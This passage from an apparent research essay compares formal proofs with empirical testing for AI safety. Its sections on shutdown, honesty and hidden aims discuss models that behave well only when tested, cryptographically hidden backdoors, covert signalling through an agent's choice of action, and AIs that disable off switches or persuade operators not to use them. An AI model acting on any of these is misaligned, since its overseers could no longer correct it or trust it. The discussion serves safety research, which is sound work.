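The models that pick the largest number lack multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the layers between attention layers in a full transformer. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a transformer with an MLP, trained to add numbers that wrap around after a fixed maximum, like hours on a clock. They explained the MLP as a form of numerical integration, in which each neuron contributes a thin rectangle to the area under a curve. This let them aim for a useful bound on the MLP's behaviour in time proportional to its number of parameters,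 far less than it would take to check every combination of inputs and neurons.

Other researchers have used compact proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that combine symmetries, such as the rotations of an icosahedron. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a philosophical framework for judging interpretability research, treats such comparisons as the method's main use. A program takes the network and a proposed explanation and computes a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. An accurate, simple explanation should produce a high minimum from a short computation, unlike one that merely sounds convincing. But all these tasks have exact right answers, and nobody has a comparably exact definition of honesty.

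### Heuristic arguments

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case limits with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded their project, has made this its main research programme. Its researchers call such estimates heuristic arguments or, more recently, "mechanistic estimates". In the four-layer example, a researcher using this approach would assume that the signs of the errors are unrelated, and estimate an error of 0.01 instead of proving a limit of 100. They would revise the estimate if someone later found a reason for the signs to be related.

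The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains how this could help with safety. Suppose a detector counts a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the model's structure gives no reason to expect the conditions to occur together, the estimated chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring how often each condition holds takes about 3 million samples in total, while seeing one catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸.

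The example also shows a disadvantage of giving up proof. A heuristic argument can be overturned by a fact that is consistent with its assumptions, which can't happen to a valid proof. If the first condition turned out always to cause the second, the estimate would rise by a factor of a million, to 10⁻¹².

Mechanistic estimates also differ from testing because they cannot rely on untested inputs resembling tested ones. Suppose a program can receive 2¹⁰⁰ different inputs, and a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0. Someone then tries 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate would add only those 100 known outputs to the total, so it would stay very close to 0 until someone supplied a structural reason for the pattern. This is a sensible precaution with a model that might behave well only when it is being tested,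 though it seems perverse for an ordinary program.

The centre's researchers conjecture that, given a suitable description of a network's structure, such an estimate can always be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computing. They call this the matching sampling principle. They also hope that an algorithm could find the description while the network trains, using about as much computing as the training. This would be an alignment tax of 100%, which the post describes as a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

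### Results for random networks

By late 2025 the centre had methods that competed with sampling on a few mathematical problems, such as estimating how much of a sphere satisfies a list of random constraints. Its most developed result, from May 2026, is a way to calculate the average output of an MLP with random parameters without running any inputs through it (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*).

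The average output of a single neuron is easy to calculate. If its two inputs are independent, each following a standard bell curve, and have weights 0.6 and 0.8, their weighted sum also follows a standard bell curve. ReLU turns the negative half into zeros, and the average output, counting the zeros, is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from ten thousand random samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

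In later layers the values are correlated and no longer follow exact bell curves. The method therefore carries forward each layer's averages, the correlations between pairs of neurons and, if computing power allows, higher-order quantities called cumulants, which describe how the values depart from a bell curve. The researchers proved that for a fixed number of layers and high enough precision, the method needs less computing than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The theorem covers smooth activation functions built from polynomials, but the experiments used ReLU.

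In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but in the current software, other steps take up most of the running time.

The results for rare events matter more for safety. The researchers changed the last layer so that the average output equaled the probability of a rare event. Using about as much compute as drawing 5,695 samples, their method estimated probabilities of around 2 in a million with an error below 30%. That many samples would almost always contain no such event, giving an estimate of zero.

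Wu and colleagues prove how accurate their method is on average over random networks, but they don't prove a limit on the error for any one network. A developer would therefore have a better estimate of the risk, but no formal guarantee about the model they release.

### Trained networks

Random networks are easier for the method because it ignores the structure that training creates. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect the estimates became less reliable as the network stopped being random.

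The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, shows how hard trained networks are to understand. It is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, some of which find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For one with 10 parameters, the researchers calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 directly from the parameters, close to the measured rate. They believe they more or less understand a model with 32 parameters.

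The researchers have not yet managed to fully explain a model with 432 parameters that is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out what several of its neurons compute, but only approximately, and the errors grow as they move to more complicated neurons. This problem remains even when they don't require proof. They say that matching sampling on most of the larger models in the collection would be a major breakthrough.

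The Alignment Research Center has since offered prizes of at least $100,000 for better estimates (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). The contest concerns random networks. AIcrowd, which runs it, calls trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, acknowledges that the centre has no complete account of what counts as structure. It also has not fully solved a single non-trivial problem that involves finding structure and using it to improve an estimate. Winer adds that a network's parameters could in principle hide its algorithm so well that no practical analysis would reveal it. The centre therefore wants to record structure as it forms during training instead of examining only the finished network.

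*Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by the centre's new executive director, compares this with the state of knowledge about current models. Researchers can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of mathematics problem, but they can't derive that figure from how the model works. The director thinks an explanation very likely exists in principle, but that there is a less than even chance that finding one is practical. The director gives the centre about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, the director thinks there is a significant chance that the centre will find out within 6 to 12 months.

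## What the cases share, and why practitioners choose empirical methods

In each of the six cases, researchers obtained a proof at some price, and developers could have used a tested method instead.

| Case | Proved property | Inputs covered | Price | Tested rival | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with differential privacy (VaultGemma) | One training sequence makes any result at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from a tiny δ | Any two training sets that differ in one sequence | 3 to 28.5 points on standard tests, and about 27 times as many training tokens as Gemma 3 1B | Ordinary training with tests for memorisation | Released in 2025; private fine-tuning is more common |
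| Image classifiers | The label stays the same | Every alteration within a small radius of one picture | About 20 points of clean accuracy on top of the cost of tested robustness (CIFAR-10, 8/255) | Training against attacks | Almost entirely research |
| Ordinary software (seL4, CompCert, cryptography) | The code meets its specification | Every permitted input | About 20 person-years for seL4, with little or no loss of speed | Testing and review | Yes |
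| Language-model agents | Untrusted text cannot change outputs labelled as trusted | Any untrusted text | About 45 points of task completion in one test of CaMeL, which has the design but no theorem | Trained resistance, detectors, KAIROS | Mostly prototypes |
| Aircraft controllers | The network never gives certain wrong instructions, or a backup keeps the aircraft safe | A region of encounters, or every situation in a model | Hours of computing for the network; more cautious operation with a backup | Simulated flights | Fallback controllers fly; proofs about networks remain research |
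| Small transformers | A minimum accuracy | Every possible list | No lost accuracy, but a practical proof guarantees only 70% to 95% for models that are right 99.9% of the time | Random sampling | No |

Proofs are in everyday use where they mostly require extra work that the developer does once, before release. Developers mostly rely on tests where a formal guarantee would make the system less accurate or leave more tasks unfinished, a loss that would affect users every time they ran it.

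The pattern has two kinds of exceptions. First, the proofs about ACAS Xu and the small transformers did not reduce accuracy, yet nobody seems to rely on them. Preserving accuracy isn't enough if a proof does not establish something users need. In ACAS Xu, a proof about one instruction did not rule out a collision a few seconds later, and few people need a guarantee of 95% accuracy for a transformer they can measure at 99.9%. Second, Google released VaultGemma despite a large loss of capability, though alongside its ordinary models. The US Census Bureau went further and used differential privacy for its main product.

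### Test scores and unseen benefits

A common explanation is that practitioners prefer testing because a guarantee lowers the scores people use to choose models, while its benefit is a failure that doesn't happen. For example, people can see that VaultGemma answers far fewer trivia questions than Gemma 3 1B, but not which phone numbers it might otherwise have revealed.

This can't be the whole explanation, because tested safety measures also lower scores and prevent events that nobody sees. Wang and colleagues tried eight defences for agents and found none that combined high trustworthiness, high usefulness and low delay. Developers still adopt some of these defences. Tests probably help by giving the benefit its own score, such as the share of attacks that succeed, which a company can report and try to reduce.

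Scoring also favours tested systems over proved ones when the two are compared on safety. Accuracy under attack can overstate a network's true robustness, since a better attack may exist, while certified accuracy can understate it, since a better verifier might certify more pictures. For a given network, further research can only lower the first figure and raise the second. A buyer who compared the best CIFAR-10 figures of each kind would choose the tested network, perhaps rightly, without noticing this difference.

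### Guarantees that leave out the likely attack

Developers may also ignore a guarantee because it covers an attack they do not expect. "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", a 2023 paper by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, argues that people who attack deployed systems mostly use simple tricks and seldom the calculated alterations that robustness researchers study. The 28 organisations that Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed for a 2020 paper worried most about poisoned training data, which a certificate for small changes to a picture does not protect against.

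De Palma and colleagues write that researchers consider robustness to strong suites of attacks sufficient for many practical uses, but that there are doubts about safety-critical ones. Cullen and colleagues add that practitioners have no clear criteria for comparing certification schemes. Even a company that wanted a certificate would therefore have trouble choosing one.

However, seL4's proof leaves out timing, and people use seL4 anyway. A proof's narrowness probably matters most when the attacks it leaves out are easier than the ones it covers. Rotating a photograph takes less skill than calculating an adversarial example. Reading a secret from tiny differences in timing usually takes more skill than exploiting an ordinary kernel bug, so a proof that rules out those bugs is still worth having.

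### Larger models and more data

Empirical methods have gained more from scale than methods with formal guarantees. Larger networks have improved empirical robustness much more than certified robustness, and for the same amount of computing, differentially private training works best with much smaller models than ordinary training does.

A developer who expects models to keep growing has good reason to avoid methods that work best on small ones. But this applies only to guarantees about the model or its training. Guarantees about the surrounding software can reduce capability less as models improve. For example, the two strongest models tested lost less capability than the average when CaMeL made them plan in advance.

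### Tools and expertise

Formal methods are hard to learn. In 2020, Hubert Garavel, Maurice ter Beek and Jaco van de Pol asked 130 experts what limits the use of these methods in industry. About seven in ten chose engineers' lack of training, the most common answer. Most of the respondents develop or teach formal methods, so they may have been more inclined to blame a lack of training than the methods themselves.

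In the Microsoft interviews, 25 of the 28 organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, whether by testing or by proof. Testing is easier for them to adopt because it resembles what software engineers already do.

AI is making expertise much less scarce, so we will soon know how much it matters. If the shortage was the main obstacle, companies should start verifying a lot more ordinary software now that AI can write the proofs. The work on Microsoft's SymCrypt and on the 123 open-source libraries suggests that this has begun. AI-written proofs will help much less with image classifiers, which lose accuracy during training, before anyone tries to prove anything about the finished network.

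### Customers and regulators

Companies do use proofs when a regulator or certifier counts them toward approval. In aviation, a supplement to the main software standard lets manufacturers replace some tests with proofs. The highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products, requires formal methods. The engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen has used the formally verified compiler CompCert for software that controls emergency generators in nuclear power plants and must meet strict safety standards.

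AI developers face no comparable demand. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and developers can use tests to show this. Regulators could hardly require proof in most cases, since nobody knows how to prove the properties they care about in a large model. Lack of demand therefore does little to explain why developers of frontier models in general choose empirical methods. It better explains the choice in training-data privacy, where a proof is available but few customers insist on it.

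The repeated loss of capability is the explanation that best fits the table. Demand helps explain why some organisations accept that loss, or pay for labour-intensive proofs.

### Differential privacy with a large epsilon

Most proofs either succeed or fail, but differential privacy has an adjustable bound, ε. A developer who finds the loss of accuracy too great can raise ε until the product works well and still truthfully call it differentially private.

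Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed practitioners for a 2019 paper and found no agreement on how to choose ε. They warned that a poor choice can provide little actual privacy, and proposed a public registry where companies would disclose their values. The computer scientist Damien Desfontaines has since kept a public list of deployments. The table gives some published values, and its last column shows how far the formal bound would let someone's confidence in a guess rise from 50%, ignoring δ.

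| Product | ε | What the guarantee protects | Factor e^ε | A 50% guess can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma | 2 | One training sequence | 7.4 | 88% |
| Google's COVID-19 mobility reports | 2.64 | One person's data for one day | 14 | 93% |
| Apple's emoji statistics | 4 | One report, with at most one per day | 55 | 98% |
| Google's Spanish keyboard model (2022) | 8.9 | Everything from one user | 7,300 | 99.99% |
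| 2020 US census, redistricting data on people | 17.14 | One person's record | 28 million | 99.999996% |

The order of the rows does not reliably show how private the products are. The keyboard model has a larger ε than the emoji statistics, but its guarantee covers everything a user typed during training, whereas a month of daily emoji reports has a bound of 120 under the standard rule for adding up privacy losses. However, Apple's software adds the noise on the phone, so the guarantee protects people from Apple as well as from outsiders.

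In its 2025 guidelines for evaluating such claims, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises readers to check the value of ε, what counts as one record, how the software implements the method and who can see the raw data. In 2023, Natalia Ponomareva and colleagues at Google suggested a rough scale in which an ε of 1 or less is strong, up to 10 is reasonable, and anything above 10 is weak or close to meaningless as a formal guarantee.

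DP-SGD can still protect records well when ε is large, as the tests by Aerni and colleagues showed. But the evidence for that protection comes from attacks that failed, as it does for any empirical method. The developer still uses the mechanism, but the proof no longer supports most of what a customer would take "differential privacy" to mean.

### The reconstruction of the 2010 census

The table's last row may show the largest sacrifice anyone has made for a privacy guarantee, because so many people depend on census data. Federal law forbids the Census Bureau to publish anything that would let someone identify a particular person's answers, and employees who disclose answers can go to prison. Since 1990 the bureau had protected the census partly by swapping the records of some households with those of similar households elsewhere. It kept the share of swapped households secret.

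The weakness was that a large set of totals can reveal the individual records behind it. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, describes an imaginary county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each of which has one brewery and one bottling company. Suppose the government never publishes a figure for a single business, only these totals of employees (the numbers here are invented):

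- North Bend businesses: 17
- South Bend businesses: 29
- breweries: 32
- bottling companies: 14
- publicly owned businesses, which are the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler: 21

The North Bend total and the bottling total both include the North Bend bottler, so subtracting the bottling total from the North Bend total cancels it out. The difference shows that the North Bend brewery has 3 more employees than the South Bend bottler. Together they have 21, so the brewery has 12 and the bottler has 9. The other two businesses then have 5 and 20.

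Bureau researchers did the same thing to the 2010 census. They used several billion of its published statistics to reconstruct a record for each of the 309 million people, giving their sex, age, race, ethnicity and census block (the smallest census area, often a city block). About 46% of the reconstructed records matched a confidential record on all five, and 71% did if the age could be off by a year.

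They then linked the records to commercial databases that contained names. When they checked the matches against the confidential answers, they found that they had correctly identified 52 million people, or 17% of the population. With a more accurate list of names and addresses, the share rose to 58%. An outside attacker couldn't have made that check, and so would have had many correct names without knowing for certain which ones were correct.

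Connecticut Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), an NPR report, says the Census Bureau's chief scientist, John Abowd, led the move to differential privacy. Officials argued that faster computers and wider access to voter lists and commercial data had made the old methods unsafe.

### The noise in the 2020 census

The bureau's program worked in three steps:

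1. It counted people by characteristics such as race and age group for the nation and for every state, county, tract, block group and block.
2. It added random noise to the counts. A few figures stayed exact, including each state's total population, which determines its seats in Congress.
3. Starting with the nation and working down, it looked for whole numbers of zero or more that came close to the noisy counts and added up correctly from one level to the next.

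The last step prevents impossible counts such as −2 residents, but it introduces a bias. Suppose a block has no residents from a certain group, and the noise is equally likely to be −2 or 2. Raising −2 to zero leaves possible results of 0 and 2, so the average is 1 when the true count is 0. Because the totals must still add up, the program tends to offset these extra people by lowering the counts for larger groups or places.

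The bureau raised ε as data users complained. Test files in April 2021 used total values of 4.5 and 12.2. For the final redistricting data, officials chose 19.61, with 17.14 for data on people and the rest for housing. At an ε of 17.14, the formal bound would allow someone's confidence in a guess about a person to rise from one in a million to about 97%.

That is the worst case, in which the attacker may already know everyone else's answers and uses every table at every geographic level. The bureau spread the total over those levels, so the bound is tighter for an attacker who knows a person's neighbourhood and wants to find their block. Even so, a total of 17 is too high for a strong guarantee.

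The high value kept most errors small. Tommy Wright and Kyle Irimata, two of the bureau's statisticians, compared the population share of an area's largest demographic group in the data with its share in the original count. The two were within five percentage points of each other at least 95% of the time in block groups of about 450 people or more, and in towns of about 200 or more. Data for single blocks are much less reliable, and the bureau advises users to combine blocks.

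Christopher Kenny and colleagues, who study redistricting, had found a serious problem in the test files. On paper, the noise tended to move people out of racially and politically mixed areas. In a 2024 study using 2010 data, they found the final method about as accurate as the older swapping method. The errors were generally no larger than other census errors, such as missed households, though they could be considerable in places with few people.

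Swapping can serve as the tested system in the formula, which would put the loss from requiring a proof close to zero. The comparison may even overstate that loss, because the reconstruction experiment suggests that the 2010 level of swapping did not protect people well enough. The bureau considered heavier swapping and wider suppression, and concluded that they would damage the data more than the proven method for the same protection.

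The proof also let the bureau be more open about its methods. The bureau had to hide its swapping rate because knowing the rate would help an attacker, but it could publish the program that added the noise. According to the Tax Policy Center's *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, the new framework let the bureau report the effect on data quality more transparently than in earlier censuses.

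### The Alabama lawsuit and the critics

Alabama, a Republican congressman and two voters sued in March 2021. They argued that the law entitled the state to accurate counts for drawing voting districts and that the bureau was deliberately supplying false ones. Sixteen other states supported the suit. In June a three-judge panel refused to block the method, largely because the final data did not exist yet and nobody could show harm from it. Alabama dropped the case that September, and states drew their maps with the noisy data.

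The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper raised the most important scientific objection, that the reconstruction experiment had no control group. Many blocks contain a lot of people, so a made-up resident of a random age and sex will often match a real one. Most blocks also have a dominant racial group, so guessing that group is usually right. In their simulation, such guesses matched about 41% of the time, not far below the bureau's 46%. They concluded that the experiment did not show a credible threat.

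Abowd and colleagues answered in 2023 with a more detailed analysis, reporting that an outsider could verify, from published data alone, that the reconstruction was perfect in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people. Within those blocks, they looked at 3.4 million people who were the only ones of their age and sex in their block and did not belong to its most common racial or ethnic group. An attacker could infer these people's race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy, whereas guessing the most common group would be wrong for all of them.

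Ruggles and Van Riper are right that the overall match rate is little evidence that confidentiality failed, because most people's answers are easy to guess. But the law protects each person, and the people whose answers are hard to guess have the most to lose. The reply's evidence that the 2010 protection failed for some of them seems convincing. It does not show that an ε of 17 was the right remedy, since the formal bound at that level would still permit many of the same inferences. To argue that the 2020 data is safer, the bureau has to rely partly on running similar attacks against it.

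### The 2026 ban on noise

The bureau had planned to use differential privacy again in 2030, but on June 4, 2026, the Commerce Department, which oversees the bureau, prohibited it. The department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) bans "noise infusion" in all new statistical products. The department prefers coarsening, which means publishing less detail through rounding, grouping or ranges, and allows suppression of figures as a last resort.

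The order removes swapping, the tested rival, as well as differential privacy, the proved method. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reports that the bureau's leaders count swapping as noise too, because it changes the values in protected records. It is still unclear how the bureau will measure disclosure risk without the formal accounting of differential privacy.

The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that noise had led to concerns about less accurate and less trustworthy statistics. According to Brookings' *What's the noise?*, supporters of the order find the older methods more transparent and easier to understand. This argument has some merit, because anyone can see that a table groups ages 20 to 29 together, but a reader can't tell how far a particular noisy count is from the truth.

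Dwork replies that coarsening and suppression fail for fine local detail, as in the brewery example, so the order will make statistics less useful, less private or both. She also considers the order political. She quotes the Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by the White House budget director, which complained that differential privacy would make it impossible to learn individuals' citizenship status from the census. The law forbids publishing that information.

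The effects soon reached other products. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, blamed the order for indefinitely delaying the 2025 results of the American Community Survey, the bureau's large yearly survey. The bureau released them on October 29, and CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) describes them as the survey's first results under the new policy. On December 4, the Census Bureau (2026) said it aimed to publish the survey's five-year estimates in January 2027.

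For the 2030 census, the bureau expects to release trial data for public comment in the middle or second half of 2027 and to make decisions in 2028. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026) report in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* that officials warned that the last redistricting file without noise dates from 1980. That file had less detail on race, no count of voting-age people, and block-level figures only for some areas. Abowd told NPR that most mapmakers would probably find coarsened data of this kind unusable. A new administration could still revoke the order before the count.

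A group co-founded by Stephen Miller, an aide to President Trump, also sued in Florida to force the bureau to issue new 2020 results. In February 2026 the court ruled that the claims were filed too late under a five-year limit, according to Democracy Docket. Two weeks later the plaintiffs filed a new version of the suit, which according to NPR challenges a different statistical technique.

### Why the bureau accepted the cost

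The bureau had several reasons to accept less accurate data in exchange for a formal guarantee, and an AI company usually lacks them. The law required the bureau to keep data confidential, and its own researchers had shown that the existing protection could fail. It also had the expertise, because it had used differential privacy for commuting data since 2008. Finally, it had no competitor. A mapmaker who disliked the noise could not get a more accurate census elsewhere, whereas someone who dislikes VaultGemma's scores can download another model in minutes.

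The bureau also kept the errors down by choosing a large ε. With an ε of 1, they would have been much larger, and Alabama might have found it easier to show harm.

The legal duty is a better explanation of why the bureau wanted privacy than of why it wanted a proof. The law specifies what the bureau must not reveal but leaves the method open, and for decades officials had judged that swapping was enough. In 2026 the acting director said that the bureau's interpretation of the law had not changed, even though its parent department had just banned the method with a proven guarantee. Michael Hawes, a statistician at the bureau, called the balance between accuracy and confidentiality "inherently a policy decision", and new policymakers had decided it differently.

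## Which alignment properties could get guarantees

The Census Bureau could choose a formal guarantee because researchers had already turned confidentiality into an inequality. Nobody has done the same for most of what people want from an advanced AI system, such as honesty or a willingness to be switched off. Four tests help to sort the properties that a proof could cover from those that it could not:

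1. Can someone state the property exactly?
2. Can a proof cover every case in which the property matters?
3. Do the proof's assumptions hold when people use the system?
4. Is a system with the guarantee still capable enough for anyone to want it?

| Property | Exact statement? | Proof for all cases? | Assumptions hold in use? | Useful capability left? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leakage of single training records | Yes | Yes | Mostly, but facts repeat across records | Yes for many fine-tuned models, less so for models trained from scratch |
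| No unauthorised data flow or tool call | Yes, once someone writes the policy | Yes, whatever the model outputs | If the software controls every channel and labels data correctly | Often, for agents with narrow jobs |
| Correctness of code an AI writes | For many programs | Yes | If the specification is right and the hardware behaves | Yes, with little loss |
| Stability under small input changes | Yes | For small networks and small changes | Attackers may make other changes | Seldom |
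| Acceptance of shutdown or correction | Yes for the switch, only in simplified models for the agent | Yes for the switch, only for idealised agents | Doubtful for the agent | Yes for the switch, unclear for the agent |
| Honesty | Only in closed settings | Not for a general language model | Unknown | Unknown |
| Absence of hidden aims | No | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| Harmlessness in open conversation | No | No | Unknown | A chatbot that refuses everything might pass the other tests |

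The answers in the first four rows come from working systems. Those properties concern what a computer stores or does, such as which file an agent opens or what a program returns, so they can be defined without describing people or their circumstances. Such a definition may miss part of what people care about. For example, VaultGemma's guarantee covers single sequences, so it doesn't fully protect someone whose address appears on forty pages. The first test is easy to meet for code that must not crash, but hard for code that must do what the customer had in mind.

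### Shutdown and correction

An AI that someone has sent to fetch coffee will fail if anyone switches it off on the way. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) uses this example to explain why a sufficiently intelligent system might disable its off switch without having any wish to survive for its own sake. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues listed five requirements for such an agent:

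- It shuts down when asked.
- It does not try to stop people from pressing the button.
- It does not try to get the button pressed.
- Any agents it creates also accept shutdown.
- Otherwise it pursues its ordinary goal.

These requirements conflict. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* proposes making shutdown the AI's main goal, so that the AI turns itself off once its abilities reach a certain level. This would remove its reason to resist shutdown, but it deliberately violates the third requirement.

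Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to meet all five. The proof concerns a simple game in which an assistant can act at once and bypass the off switch, propose an action and wait for a person's decision, or shut itself down. The assistant adds up five scores, each multiplied by a weight:

> total = α₁ × deference + α₂ × keeping the switch usable + α₃ × truthfulness + α₄ × avoiding irreversible effects + α₅ × success at the task

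Deference scores 1 for waiting and −1 for acting at once or shutting down. Truthfulness is also 1 or −1, the score for irreversible effects runs from −1 to 0, and the task score lies between −B and B. The weights must be far enough apart that no success at the task can make up for a safety failure. One of the conditions is

> α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

Suppose B = 10, α₃ = 42, α₄ = 41 and α₅ = 1. The right-hand side is 72.5, so α₁ = 73 is enough. The assistant then loses 2 × 73 = 146 points in deference if it acts without permission. It could gain at most 145 points elsewhere: 84 for truthfulness, 41 for avoiding irreversible effects and 20 for the task. The switch score adds nothing because waiting leaves the switch as it was. An assistant that maximises its total score therefore always waits.

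The theorem is correct, but it assumes that the assistant maximises exactly this total, and nobody knows how to train a language model that provably maximises a chosen formula. A drawback of the guarantee is that the assistant asks for permission before every action. Nayebi proves that a corrigible assistant can still do more harm than good. The proof that people benefit on balance assumes a vigilant overseer, but few people stay vigilant when they have to approve everything.

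Another theorem covers longer tasks and allows for imperfect training. It bounds the probability that the assistant ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. However, the learned scores must be close to the true ones in every possible history, which testing cannot establish. The theorem's conditions also severely restrict planning by limiting the discount factor γ, which is the value to the assistant now of a point at the next step. Every safety margin must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible score per step. The smallest margin is less than α₄, and the required ordering makes the largest score more than 4.5 times α₄, so the conditions can hold only if γ is below 0.1.

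Such an assistant gives a reward two steps away less than a hundredth of its full weight, so it hardly plans, whereas the agents people worry about do. The bound also grows more than tenfold with each extra step, and over ten steps it multiplies the training error by more than a billion. The multi-step result therefore provides little assurance about an agent that works for hours, though a better proof might relax these conditions.

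Developers can get a more practical guarantee by separating the shutdown switch from the agent's motives. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues for a small, simple shutdown module that engineers could rigorously verify and that would work even if programmers had made large mistakes elsewhere. Proving that ordinary software stops a process and cancels its passwords is quite feasible. But the paper also calls for an AI that has no incentive to remove or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it. A proof about the module can't establish either property, or show that the AI won't talk its operators out of using it.

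### Honesty

Nayebi's truthfulness score is an example of an exact definition of honesty. The assistant may use only a limited formal language, in which every sentence is true in some states of the world and false in the others. The assistant scores 1 if everything it says is true and −1 otherwise.

This definition works in a game where it can refer to the true state, but it differs from what people usually mean by honesty. An assistant that repeats a mistake in good faith scores −1, and one that misleads a customer with carefully chosen facts scores 1. For real language models, Nayebi suggests measuring this score by checking answers against reference material. The theorem uses the exact definition, but whether a real model meets it is an empirical question.

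Under a definition of honesty closer to the everyday one, an AI would never assert what it believes to be false. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that proving this would require a reliable way to extract the system's beliefs, which is difficult for models whose workings nobody understands.

Narrower substitutes can pass the first two tests. An airline could put its chatbot behind software that releases a departure time only if it matches the timetable for the flight the customer named. A proof could then guarantee that every released time matches the timetable, whatever the model outputs. The proof would not show that the timetable is right, and it would not cover the chatbot's advice on which flight to take.

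### Hidden aims

A model with hidden aims would behave well while people were training or testing it, then pursue those aims once it had the chance. There is no accepted definition of an "aim" in terms of a network's parameters, so researchers can't state exactly what to prove. They could instead try to prove something that would follow from having no hidden aims, such as that the model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test. But the proof would have to cover inputs that nobody has thought of, and compact proofs are still weak even for transformers that pick the largest of four numbers.

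Inspecting the finished model may also be hopeless in the worst case. Dalrymple and colleagues note that someone could plant a backdoor that changes the model's behaviour on a secret input and is cryptographically hard to find without knowing that input. This result concerns deliberate sabotage, and ordinary training may never produce anything so well hidden. Still, it suggests that a developer who wants a guarantee should control how the model is made, or limit what it can do, instead of relying on inspecting it afterwards.

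The guarantee from information-flow control holds even if an attacker controls the model. But a model with hidden aims could still make harmful choices within its permissions. For instance, an agent that may pick any of a thousand acceptable delivery schedules could send a message of about ten bits through its choice. A checker can close that channel by accepting a schedule only if it is provably the single best one, so the model must give that answer or decline. This limits the method to problems with one right answer, which rules out most of what people ask language models to do.

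### Harmlessness in open conversation

Whether an answer does harm depends on who reads it. A neighbour's working hours are useful to both a courier and a burglar. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a robust definition of harmful advice would need a very detailed model of the world, and that people would still disagree about borderline cases.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks safety specifications from level 0, no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. Written rules that a language model interprets are at level 2, and hand-written rules for limited, easily formalised properties are at level 3. Companies give chatbots written rules, but a proof that a chatbot follows those rules as a language model interprets them would be only as good as that model's judgement.

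*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that passes each of a model's outputs to a "judge" and replaces any that the judge rejects with a harmless stock reply. As long as the model and the judge always finish, the system provably never releases an output that the judge would reject. The proof takes a few lines and works for a model of any size, but it doesn't show that the judge's decisions are correct. The safety of the outputs therefore depends on the judge, and for open conversation the only available judges are other language models or people.

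### What Rice's theorem rules out

Several researchers, including Melo and colleagues, connect alignment with a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property that depends on what a program does, rather than how it is written, and that some programs have and others lack. Rice proved that, for any such property, no single algorithm can correctly determine for every possible program whether the program has it.

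No verifier can correctly label every AI "safe" or "unsafe", because an AI can contain the verifier. Someone could write an AI that runs the verifier on the AI's own code and then does the opposite of what the label predicts. The AI does something unsafe if the label is "safe" and behaves safely if the label is "unsafe", so the label is wrong in both cases.

The theorem doesn't rule out every kind of verifier. A verifier that may answer "don't know" can be right every time it answers "safe", and every sound but incomplete verifier works this way. The theorem also doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. It applies to operating systems as much as to AI, yet engineers were able to verify the seL4 kernel because they designed it to be provable. Melo and colleagues draw the same conclusion for AI. Engineers can start with a few parts and ways of combining them that provably preserve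 a property, then build infinitely many systems that have it.

Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether one test could recognise, in every machine, traits such as being moral or contained. That question matters less to a developer, who needs to check one machine at a time.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) is more pessimistic. It accepts that a verifier can check one fixed system at one moment, though in the worst case this may take far too much computation. It focuses mainly on AIs that rewrite themselves, and proves that no algorithm can determine, for every such AI, whether a safety property that holds now will still hold after its next change. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only narrow systems, whose behaviour has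 stopped changing, can keep a safety certificate automatically.

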